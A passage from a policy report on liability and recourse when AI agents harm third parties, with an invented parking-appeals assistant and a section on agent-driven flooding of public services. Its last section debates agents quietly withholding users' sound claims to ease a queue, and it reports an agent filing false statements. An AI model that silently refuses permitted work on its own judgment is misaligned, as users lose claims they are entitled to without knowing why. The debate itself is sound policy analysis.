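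### Terms that make the customer responsible

Contracts can move the cost of harm from one company to another. Meta's new terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, make business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. Customers who use its business agents must also indemnify Meta, covering its losses and legal fees if someone sues over that use. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* gives the example of an agent that misstates a shop's refund policy. The shop may have to answer to its customer or a regulator and also pay for Meta's defence.

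Smaller vendors use similar language. Sanity's *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) makes the subscriber responsible for all actions and omissions that rely on the AI's output. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Anthropic warns that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended".

One argument for such clauses is that the operator chooses the task and writes the template, and a developer with thousands of customers can't check every use. But the operator knows less about how the model behaves and can't change it. The operator often can't negotiate the clauses either, since a business that rejects Meta's terms has to stop using Meta's products commercially.

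The warden never accepted any terms, so these clauses can't stop her from suing the developer. But if she won, an indemnity clause could require the operator to reimburse the developer. The driver did accept the operator's terms, but consumer law in many countries invalidates unfair clauses in contracts with individuals.

| Legal route | The driver's argument | The warden's argument | Main obstacle |
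|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The operator acted for her and did so carelessly | The driver must answer for a statement filed in her name | No settled rule on whether such an operator is the driver's agent |
| Negligence | The operator should have checked the photograph and asked about the machine | The operator should have foreseen the harm to her | The driver approved the form, and the warden is a stranger to the operator |
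| Product liability | The template was defective | The template was defective | The losses are purely financial |
| Contract | The operator promised a competent service | None, since she has no contract | Clauses that make the customer responsible |

### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known decision. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answer. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt was also Air Canada's customer, so his success is weak evidence of the warden's chances.

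*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to her position. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and claims that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He sued Workday, although the employers had chosen to use the tool. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claims. Workday denies discrimination, and neither ruling decided whether its tools discriminated.

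Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI tests whether a third party can sue the maker of an AI tool. She alleges that the company's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued only the company, not the users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Her claims include strict product liability and negligence, so a decision could clarify how far a developer is liable to a third party when a user gave the harmful instruction. The case was pending in February 2026.

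Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case and points to its published report on the Hugging Face attack and its decision to hold back an unsafe model. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order could prevent later harm, but it would not compensate anyone.

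### What is changing in law

In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses a gap in American hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly requires intentional conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but failed to take reasonable precautions.

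Hawley argues that developers will take more care if they have to pay for the damage. Many Republicans reply that new rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Speakers at the panel Keith covered argued more narrowly that prosecutors shouldn't assume a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. The bill partly addresses this concern because a developer would be liable only if it had reason to know of the danger. The bill wouldn't help the driver or the warden, because the hypothetical assistant filed its form on a website it was allowed to use.

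Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act could be more useful to third parties because it would make it easier for them to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Someone like the warden can't protect herself through a contract and may struggle to show that a developer owed her a duty. But under the Act, a developer may have to pay for an operator's mistakes, such as the faulty template. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) criticised an earlier liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, because companies would have to spend time and money on precautions instead of on staying ahead in AI. Precautions do take time and money, but if companies skip them, the people they harm may bear the cost instead.

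A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would come closest to covering the warden's loss. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft covers financial and reputational harm and makes contract clauses unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. It also includes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any party that contributed to the harm. If a court found a bankrupt operator 70% responsible for a $10,000 loss and the developer 30%, the victim would normally receive only $3,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, she could collect all $10,000 from the developer. However, a developer that might have to pay more than its share might refuse to supply small operators.

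American bills lapse if they haven't passed when a Congress ends, so in January 2027 their sponsors will have to start again.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the damage, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

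The directive helps consumers by letting them win without understanding how a system works internally, but critics object that a company could have to pay for a defect that nobody has proved. The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and the loss of data that they didn't use for professional purposes. A person whose agent deleted her family photographs might therefore have a claim, but the hypothetical driver and warden wouldn't. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so compensation for losses like the warden's still depends on each country's own law.

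### When nobody sues

Even a strong legal claim is not worth pursuing if it costs more than it could recover. Suppose ten of the invented assistant's users each lose $60 a month because of false statements. Together they lose $7,200 a year, but none of them will hire a lawyer over $60 a month.

This also weakens the operator's incentive to prevent the mistakes. If a check on photographs costs $3,000 a year and prevents all these losses, it is worth having. But if only one user in ten demands her money back, the operator expects to pay $720 a year, so it saves money by leaving the fault in place.

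Liability works even less well for delays in the appeals queue. The tribunal decides 10,000 appeals a month, so each filing delays everyone behind it by about four minutes. Thousands of drivers may wait weeks longer, but none of them can sue over the four minutes that a single filing adds, and most of the filings that caused the delay were lawful.

### Collective claims and redress orders

In a collective action, many people combine their small claims into one case, which works well when their losses share a cause. Suppose a bad update ruined all 5,000 of a month's filings, and 40% of them would otherwise have succeeded. The drivers would have lost $60 on each of 2,000 filings, or $120,000 in total. A lawyer might take that case, and one faulty update would be fairly easy to prove. Scattered mistakes worth $7,200 a year would be much less attractive to a lawyer, especially if each had a different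 cause.

Terms of service can also block collective actions. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Business Hub in November 2026, the terms required private arbitration and barred class actions, although businesses had 30 days to opt out of the arbitration. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that, hours after Digiday first contacted OpenAI about the terms, the company narrowed the claims businesses had to give up. These terms bind customers, so they wouldn't prevent a group of wardens from suing.

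Regulators can recover small losses without waiting for anyone to sue. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and order it to compensate customers. The US Federal Trade Commission often has to complete a longer internal case before seeking refunds in court, because in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its practice of going straight to court for them under its general powers. Both agencies mainly protect consumers, so they would help the driver more than the warden.

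### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance provides money to pay valid claims that the policy covers. Keith's panel discussed a compulsory scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law on nuclear accidents. That law requires nuclear plants to carry insurance and to share, up to a limit, the costs of an accident that exceed it. A similar scheme could ensure that victims are paid even if one AI company is bankrupt, and insurers might charge careless companies more. But a limit on payments can leave victims or taxpayers to cover the remaining costs.

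Insurers also rely on claims arriving independently. An insurer that covers 1,000 operators can plan for a few claims a month. If all of them use the same model, one faulty update could produce 1,000 claims in a week. The insurer would have to hold much more money in reserve, charge more, or exclude such failures from its policies.

A compensation fund can pay people without making them prove fault. In the invented city, a levy of 20 cents on each of the assistant's filings would raise $1,000 a month, enough to cover the $600 that users lose and leave $400 for administration and other victims. The fund's staff would check the action record and the tribunal's decision before paying. The levy should rise when an operator's tool causes more claims, so that operators still have a financial reason to prevent mistakes.

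A fund could also pay people for waiting, but it would need far more money and wouldn't shorten the queue. Even paying $5 to each of the 12,000 drivers who appeal in a month would cost $60,000, or $12 for each of the assistant's filings.

### Recourse in practice

For most people, recourse matters more than a right to sue. The warden would much rather have someone withdraw the false statement on the day she sees it than win $900 two years later. Four things would make this possible:

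1. **Notice.** The tribunal tells the warden about the accusation, and the filing states that an AI agent prepared it. OpenAI has notified what it calls "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities, so developers can contact outsiders once they know whom they have affected.
2. **An action reference.** The notice gives her the filing's number in the operator's action records, so she doesn't have to find out which model the assistant used.
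3. **A human who can reverse the action.** The reviewer can see the photograph and its date, and has the authority to ask the tribunal to strike out the statement. The reviewer should also tell the driver, who may want to rely on the broken ticket machine instead.
4. **A deadline.** The operator replies within, say, five working days, and always before the hearing. If it refuses or doesn't answer, she can go to an independent adjudicator.

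American credit reporting already works in a similar way for people who never chose to deal with the company that holds their data. A lender that refuses someone a loan because of a credit report must tell them which agency supplied it. If they dispute an entry, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete information it can't verify. Consumer groups have long complained that agencies often just ask the lender whether its record is right and accept the answer. The operator in the parking example could make the same mistake by asking its assistant whether the filing was accurate, so the reviewer should check the city's register of signs instead.

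AI companies' own rules cover only part of this. Anthropic's updated usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, it requires a human with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk legal, health and financial uses. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) says the policy also applies to businesses that build products on Claude. The reviewer might catch a false statement before anyone files it, but requiring human review doesn't ensure that the warden learns the statement exists or whom to contact.

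Desai and Riedl suggest that agents explain their actions so that users can see when and how to reverse them, or stop them in advance. The most useful explanation for the driver would be short: "I found no sign in a photograph from March 2024. Was there one when you parked?" This would give her a reason to check before she approved the form.

The operator cannot reverse every harm. If the tribunal has already rejected the appeal, the operator can only ask it to reopen the case, and refund the driver if the tribunal refuses. The city would have to end the warden's suspension and restore her pay. If people use agents to write complaints, the complaints can overwhelm a recourse desk, so the operator should first deal with cases where a hearing or someone's income is at stake.

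The operator should also look for victims who haven't complained. Once staff learn of the faulty template from the warden's complaint, they can search the action records for other filings that used it with an old photograph. They can then correct the appeals that are still open and refund the drivers who lost, including the ten users who would never have sued over $60.

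## Reducing harm when every instruction was legitimate

Even if the operator of the hypothetical appeals assistant corrects every false filing and refunds its users, the tribunal will still receive 12,000 appeals a month and decide only 10,000. The queue will keep growing, even though nobody has broken a rule, unless somebody discourages appeals, filters out weak ones, makes appeals unnecessary or pays for more decisions.

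Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases of agentic flooding. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of them, made requests harder to submit in 14 and redesigned part of the service in 13. The researchers did not measure whether these responses worked, so their assessment is based mostly on earlier surges and theory.

| Response | Who must act | Who pays | Effect on people with a good claim | How people can evade it |
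|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price or ration access | The service, sometimes with a new law | Applicants | Some give up, especially poorer people | Use other names, or split one long complaint into several |
| Change the tool | The operator or developer | The operator, in lost sales | Better prepared claims, but some wrong advice | Switch to a tool without the checks |
| Change the service | The public body, often with a new law | The public body, mostly in advance | Some no longer have to claim at all | The public body can apply the change narrowly |
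| Add capacity | The service and whoever sets its budget | Taxpayers, or the organisations people complain about | Faster decisions, unless software misjudges them | Write claims to suit the sorting software |

### Fees, quotas and length limits

A service that already takes payments can introduce fees quickly. Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. People who sue in England and Wales pay between £35 and £10,000 unless they are exempt. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* calls these fees a potentially effective filter on AI-drafted claims.

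A fee can also deter well-founded appeals. Suppose 40% of the invented city's appeals are well founded, or 4,800 of the 12,000. If the fee deters people at random and brings the total down to 10,000, 800 of the 2,000 deterred appeals are well founded. At $60 a fine, those 800 drivers pay $48,000 a month that they don't owe. The backlog also remains, because the tribunal can only reduce it if appeals fall below 10,000.

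In theory, a fee would screen out weak appeals better than chance if all drivers knew how strong their cases were and could spare the money. An appeal with a 90% chance of cancelling a $60 fine is worth $54 to the driver, while one with a 5% chance is worth $3, so a $5 fee would deter only drivers with weak cases. But many drivers don't know how strong their cases are, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers mostly deter poorer and less digitally literate people.

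The tribunal could refund the fee to drivers who win. The expected cost of a strong appeal would then be 50 cents (10% of $5), compared with $4.75 for a weak one. Drivers who can't afford to pay $5 upfront would still need an exemption.

Another option is to charge only businesses that file for other people. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, charges professional representatives but not consumers. Some representatives take up to 30% of an award. The Service has seen representatives respond to a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages written using AI.

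Representatives brought about 37,100 cases in July to September 2024 but only 4,300 a year later, after the charge began, according to IFA Magazine's *Financial Ombudsman Service continues to see a fall in cases*. A regulator's pause on motor finance complaints explains part of the drop but not most of it, because those complaints fell by only about 7,300. The remaining cases seem to be better prepared. The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after ‘extraordinary demand’* reports that the share of cases that representatives withdrew or abandoned fell from over a third to just under a fifth.

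Complaints from everyone else rose from 36,600 to 42,000 over the same year, so some consumers may have stopped using a representative and complained themselves, which AI makes easier. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the service now expects 228,600 complaints this financial year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and considers consumers' use of AI one of the causes.

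Quotas work best when a few people file many requests. The ICO, the UK regulator, says in its May 2026 guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that authorities may consider refusing repeated requests for similar information, or large numbers of related requests from a campaign. But nearly all the appeals in the invented city come from different drivers, so a limit of one appeal per driver per month would barely reduce the total. If the tribunal instead accepted only the first 10,000 appeals each month, the assistant could file its users' appeals as soon as the month began, and drivers who write their own might find no places left.

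Fees and quotas also don't make requests shorter. According to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, some ombudsmen are introducing limits on the length of complaints or on attachments. National Law Review's *In an AI World, Is It Time to Impose Word Limits*, discussing employee complaints, suggests that 2,000 words are enough to summarise any dispute. It would exempt supporting evidence and allow extensions for people with disabilities or those writing in a second language. These exceptions protect good claims, but they also let people submit the rest of a long argument as evidence.

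Banning AI-written requests would be a worse solution. The ICO says that using AI does not make a request invalid, even if the request cites cases that don't exist. Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026) warns that AI detection software is unreliable and may be unfair to multilingual or disabled people. The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman* reports that the Property Ombudsman won't ask people to declare AI use, because "legitimate complaints" should not face "unnecessary barriers".

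### Better questions before filing

The operator of the invented assistant could limit its filings to 3,000 a month by turning away 2,000 of its 5,000 users at random. But the comparison with a similar city suggested that about 40% of users would have appealed without the assistant, so about 800 of those turned away would file for themselves. Total appeals would fall by only about 1,200, to 10,800, and the operator would turn away drivers with good cases too.

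Checking the strength of each case would work better. If the assistant's users resemble other drivers, about 3,000 of its 5,000 filings are weak. Before filing, it could ask whether the ticket machine was working and whether the driver has a photograph, then tell her how likely she is to win. If 2,000 drivers with weak cases gave up, appeals would fall to 10,000. If the assistant also wrongly discouraged 5% of the 2,000 users with good cases, 100 drivers would lose out, compared with 800 under the random fee. The assistant should still let any driver file a truthful appeal after hearing its advice.

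The same kind of question could prevent some complaints to ombudsmen. Haines reports that the Welsh ombudsman's office receives complaints that people have not yet raised with the public body concerned, and that AI tools misinform people about the office's powers. A tool could ask, "Have you complained to the council first?"

The ICO offers public bodies a notice for people who use AI. It tells them to check that they are asking only for information they want and that the facts are right. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026) uses similar wording. A notice is easy to provide, but people who trust their chatbot may ignore it. Building the checks into the tool would reach more people.

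After a complaint arrives, a person can also ask what the complainant wants. In an example from the Legal Ombudsman's *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026), a client sends his law firm an aggressive letter citing three cases, two of which don't exist. The firm phones him and learns he wants a smaller bill and an apology. Settling the complaint takes an hour. This approach protects people with a good claim, but it takes staff time that a tool could have saved by asking him what he wanted before it wrote the letter.

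Operators have little reason to add such checks on their own. If the hypothetical operator charges $5 a filing and its checks lead 2,000 drivers a month not to file, it loses $10,000 in monthly fees, and some of those drivers may switch to a rival that files everything. The tribunal could remove this disadvantage by accepting automated filings only from assistants that ask the same questions.

### Cancelling bad fines before anyone appeals

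The city can cancel fines that its own records show are invalid, which would reduce appeals without deterring anyone from making them. For example, if a ticket machine's log shows it was broken on Tuesday morning, the city can cancel every fine issued there that morning for not having a ticket.

Suppose the city finds 6,000 clearly invalid fines a month, and a third of the drivers who received them would have appealed. Cancelling those fines prevents 2,000 appeals, as many as the fee does, but with very different results.

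| Each month in the invented city | Fee that deters at random | Cancelling clearly invalid fines |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals the tribunal receives | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Well-founded appeals among them | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Drivers with a good case who are put off | 800 | 0 |
| Drivers whose invalid fines the city cancels without an appeal | 0 | 6,000 |

Of those 6,000 drivers, 4,000 would have paid without appealing. The city gives up $240,000 a month that it was never entitled to, which may explain why it would prefer a fee. It could avoid most of this loss by treating very few fines as "clearly" invalid, or by not recording when machines break down. An auditor could check for this by counting how many of the fines later overturned by the tribunal the city could have cancelled from its own records.

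The success rate at the tribunal would fall from 40% to 28%, because the cases that are easiest to win would no longer reach it. An overseer who didn't know about the cancellations might conclude that more drivers were abusing the system.

Automatic cancellation could repeat the mistake of Robodebt by applying one bad rule to everybody. The city can reduce this danger by letting the software cancel fines but never impose them. A bad rule would then cost the city money instead of fining drivers who had done nothing wrong.

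Other services could make similar changes. A government that already knows someone's income could pay a benefit without waiting for an application. A form with a few specific questions takes less time to read than a long letter, and a simpler rule leaves less to dispute. Schmitz and colleagues favour such redesigns because they can improve access while reducing work, but the 13 cases they found were all small changes, such as a South Korean service for checking whether case numbers are genuine. Larger reforms often need new laws and can take years, so a government that waits for a surge may have nothing ready except fees and other barriers.

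### More staff and AI triage

The hypothetical tribunal could also decide more appeals. If each decision costs $20, another 2,000 a month would cost $40,000. This would protect everyone's right to appeal, but shorter waits might attract drivers who had given up, so the tribunal might need even more capacity. It would also have to decide more than 12,000 appeals a month to reduce the backlog.

Public bodies often can't raise extra money themselves. The Welsh ombudsman had to request a budget increase, almost half of it to cope with demand. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that councils get no extra funding when complaints rise, according to Media Drum World.

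The organisation that people complain about could pay instead. The Legal Ombudsman charges law firms a case fee but can waive it if the firm handled the complaint reasonably. The invented tribunal could charge the city about $8.33 for each of the 4,800 appeals it loses, which would cover the $40,000. The city would then have a financial reason to cancel invalid fines early.

AI could reduce the cost of each decision. The ICO suggests using it to sort incoming requests, search records and help draft replies. Most of the AI tools that Schmitz and colleagues found do a single task; one in Brazil, for example, looks for fake medical certificates. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman uses AI for administrative work but promises that a person will make every decision.

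That promise matters most when software sorts cases into strong and weak. If the invented tribunal's software wrongly rejected 2% of well-founded appeals, 96 drivers a month would lose good cases. The software would be safer if it only picked out appeals that look certain to succeed, so that staff could approve them quickly, and left the rest in the normal queue. Assistants might learn to write appeals that the software rates as strong, so staff would still have to check the evidence.

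AI can also create more work if everyone uses it to write more. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk* reports that South Africa's National Financial Ombud receives AI-written complaints of 150 pages or more, and that the companies involved now use AI to reply. The ombud's staff have to read both, so a limit on length should apply to complaints and replies.

### Should an agent consider the queue?

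Some of these measures require an agent to do less than its user asks. People disagree about whether developers should go further and train agents to weigh the effects on third parties.

The argument for doing so is that some of the burden of a user's request falls on other people. In the invented city, each appeal delays everyone behind it by about 4.3 minutes. Another 12,000 drivers file in the month after a driver joins the queue, so her appeal adds about 36 days to their combined waiting time. If each day of waiting costs a driver 50 cents, her appeal costs them about $18 in total. A weak appeal worth $3 to her therefore does more harm than good. She can't see this, but a developer with data from thousands of filings could estimate it.

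This argument doesn't justify holding back a strong appeal, which is worth $54 to her. It also depends heavily on the price put on a day's wait, which a developer has no special authority to set.

The opposing argument is that an agent owes loyalty to its user. A driver who asks for help needs to know that the assistant isn't secretly working for the city or for other drivers. Lawyers must not mislead a court, but nobody expects them to withhold a client's sound claim because the court is busy. People who can afford a lawyer would still file, so an agent that withheld sound claims would mainly disadvantage those who can't.

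Letting companies decide whose claims are worth making also carries risks. A developer that sells software to the city might have a commercial reason to discourage appeals against the city. Assistants that share a model might all refuse the same driver. And if the queue exists because the city issues bad fines, agents that hold back claims would be protecting the city from the consequences of its mistakes.

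Agents that try to allow for congestion can also make it worse, as they did in Ezaki and colleagues' traffic game. Those agents were trying to shorten their own trips, so the experiment doesn't show how agents that cared about other people would behave. But if every assistant held back whenever the tribunal was busy, appeals could swing between too many and too few.

Both sides can agree that an agent should give honest advice about a weak case, which saves the driver trouble and shortens the queue, and that it should refuse to make false statements, which protects the warden without denying the driver anything she is entitled to. They disagree about sound claims that add to a harmful total. The case for loyalty is stronger there, because a tribunal or legislature can ration access openly and people can challenge its decision, whereas they may never learn that an agent held back. If a public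 body sets a limit, agents should follow it and tell their users. Otherwise, the assistant can tell the driver how long the wait is and how likely she is to win, and let her decide whether to appeal.
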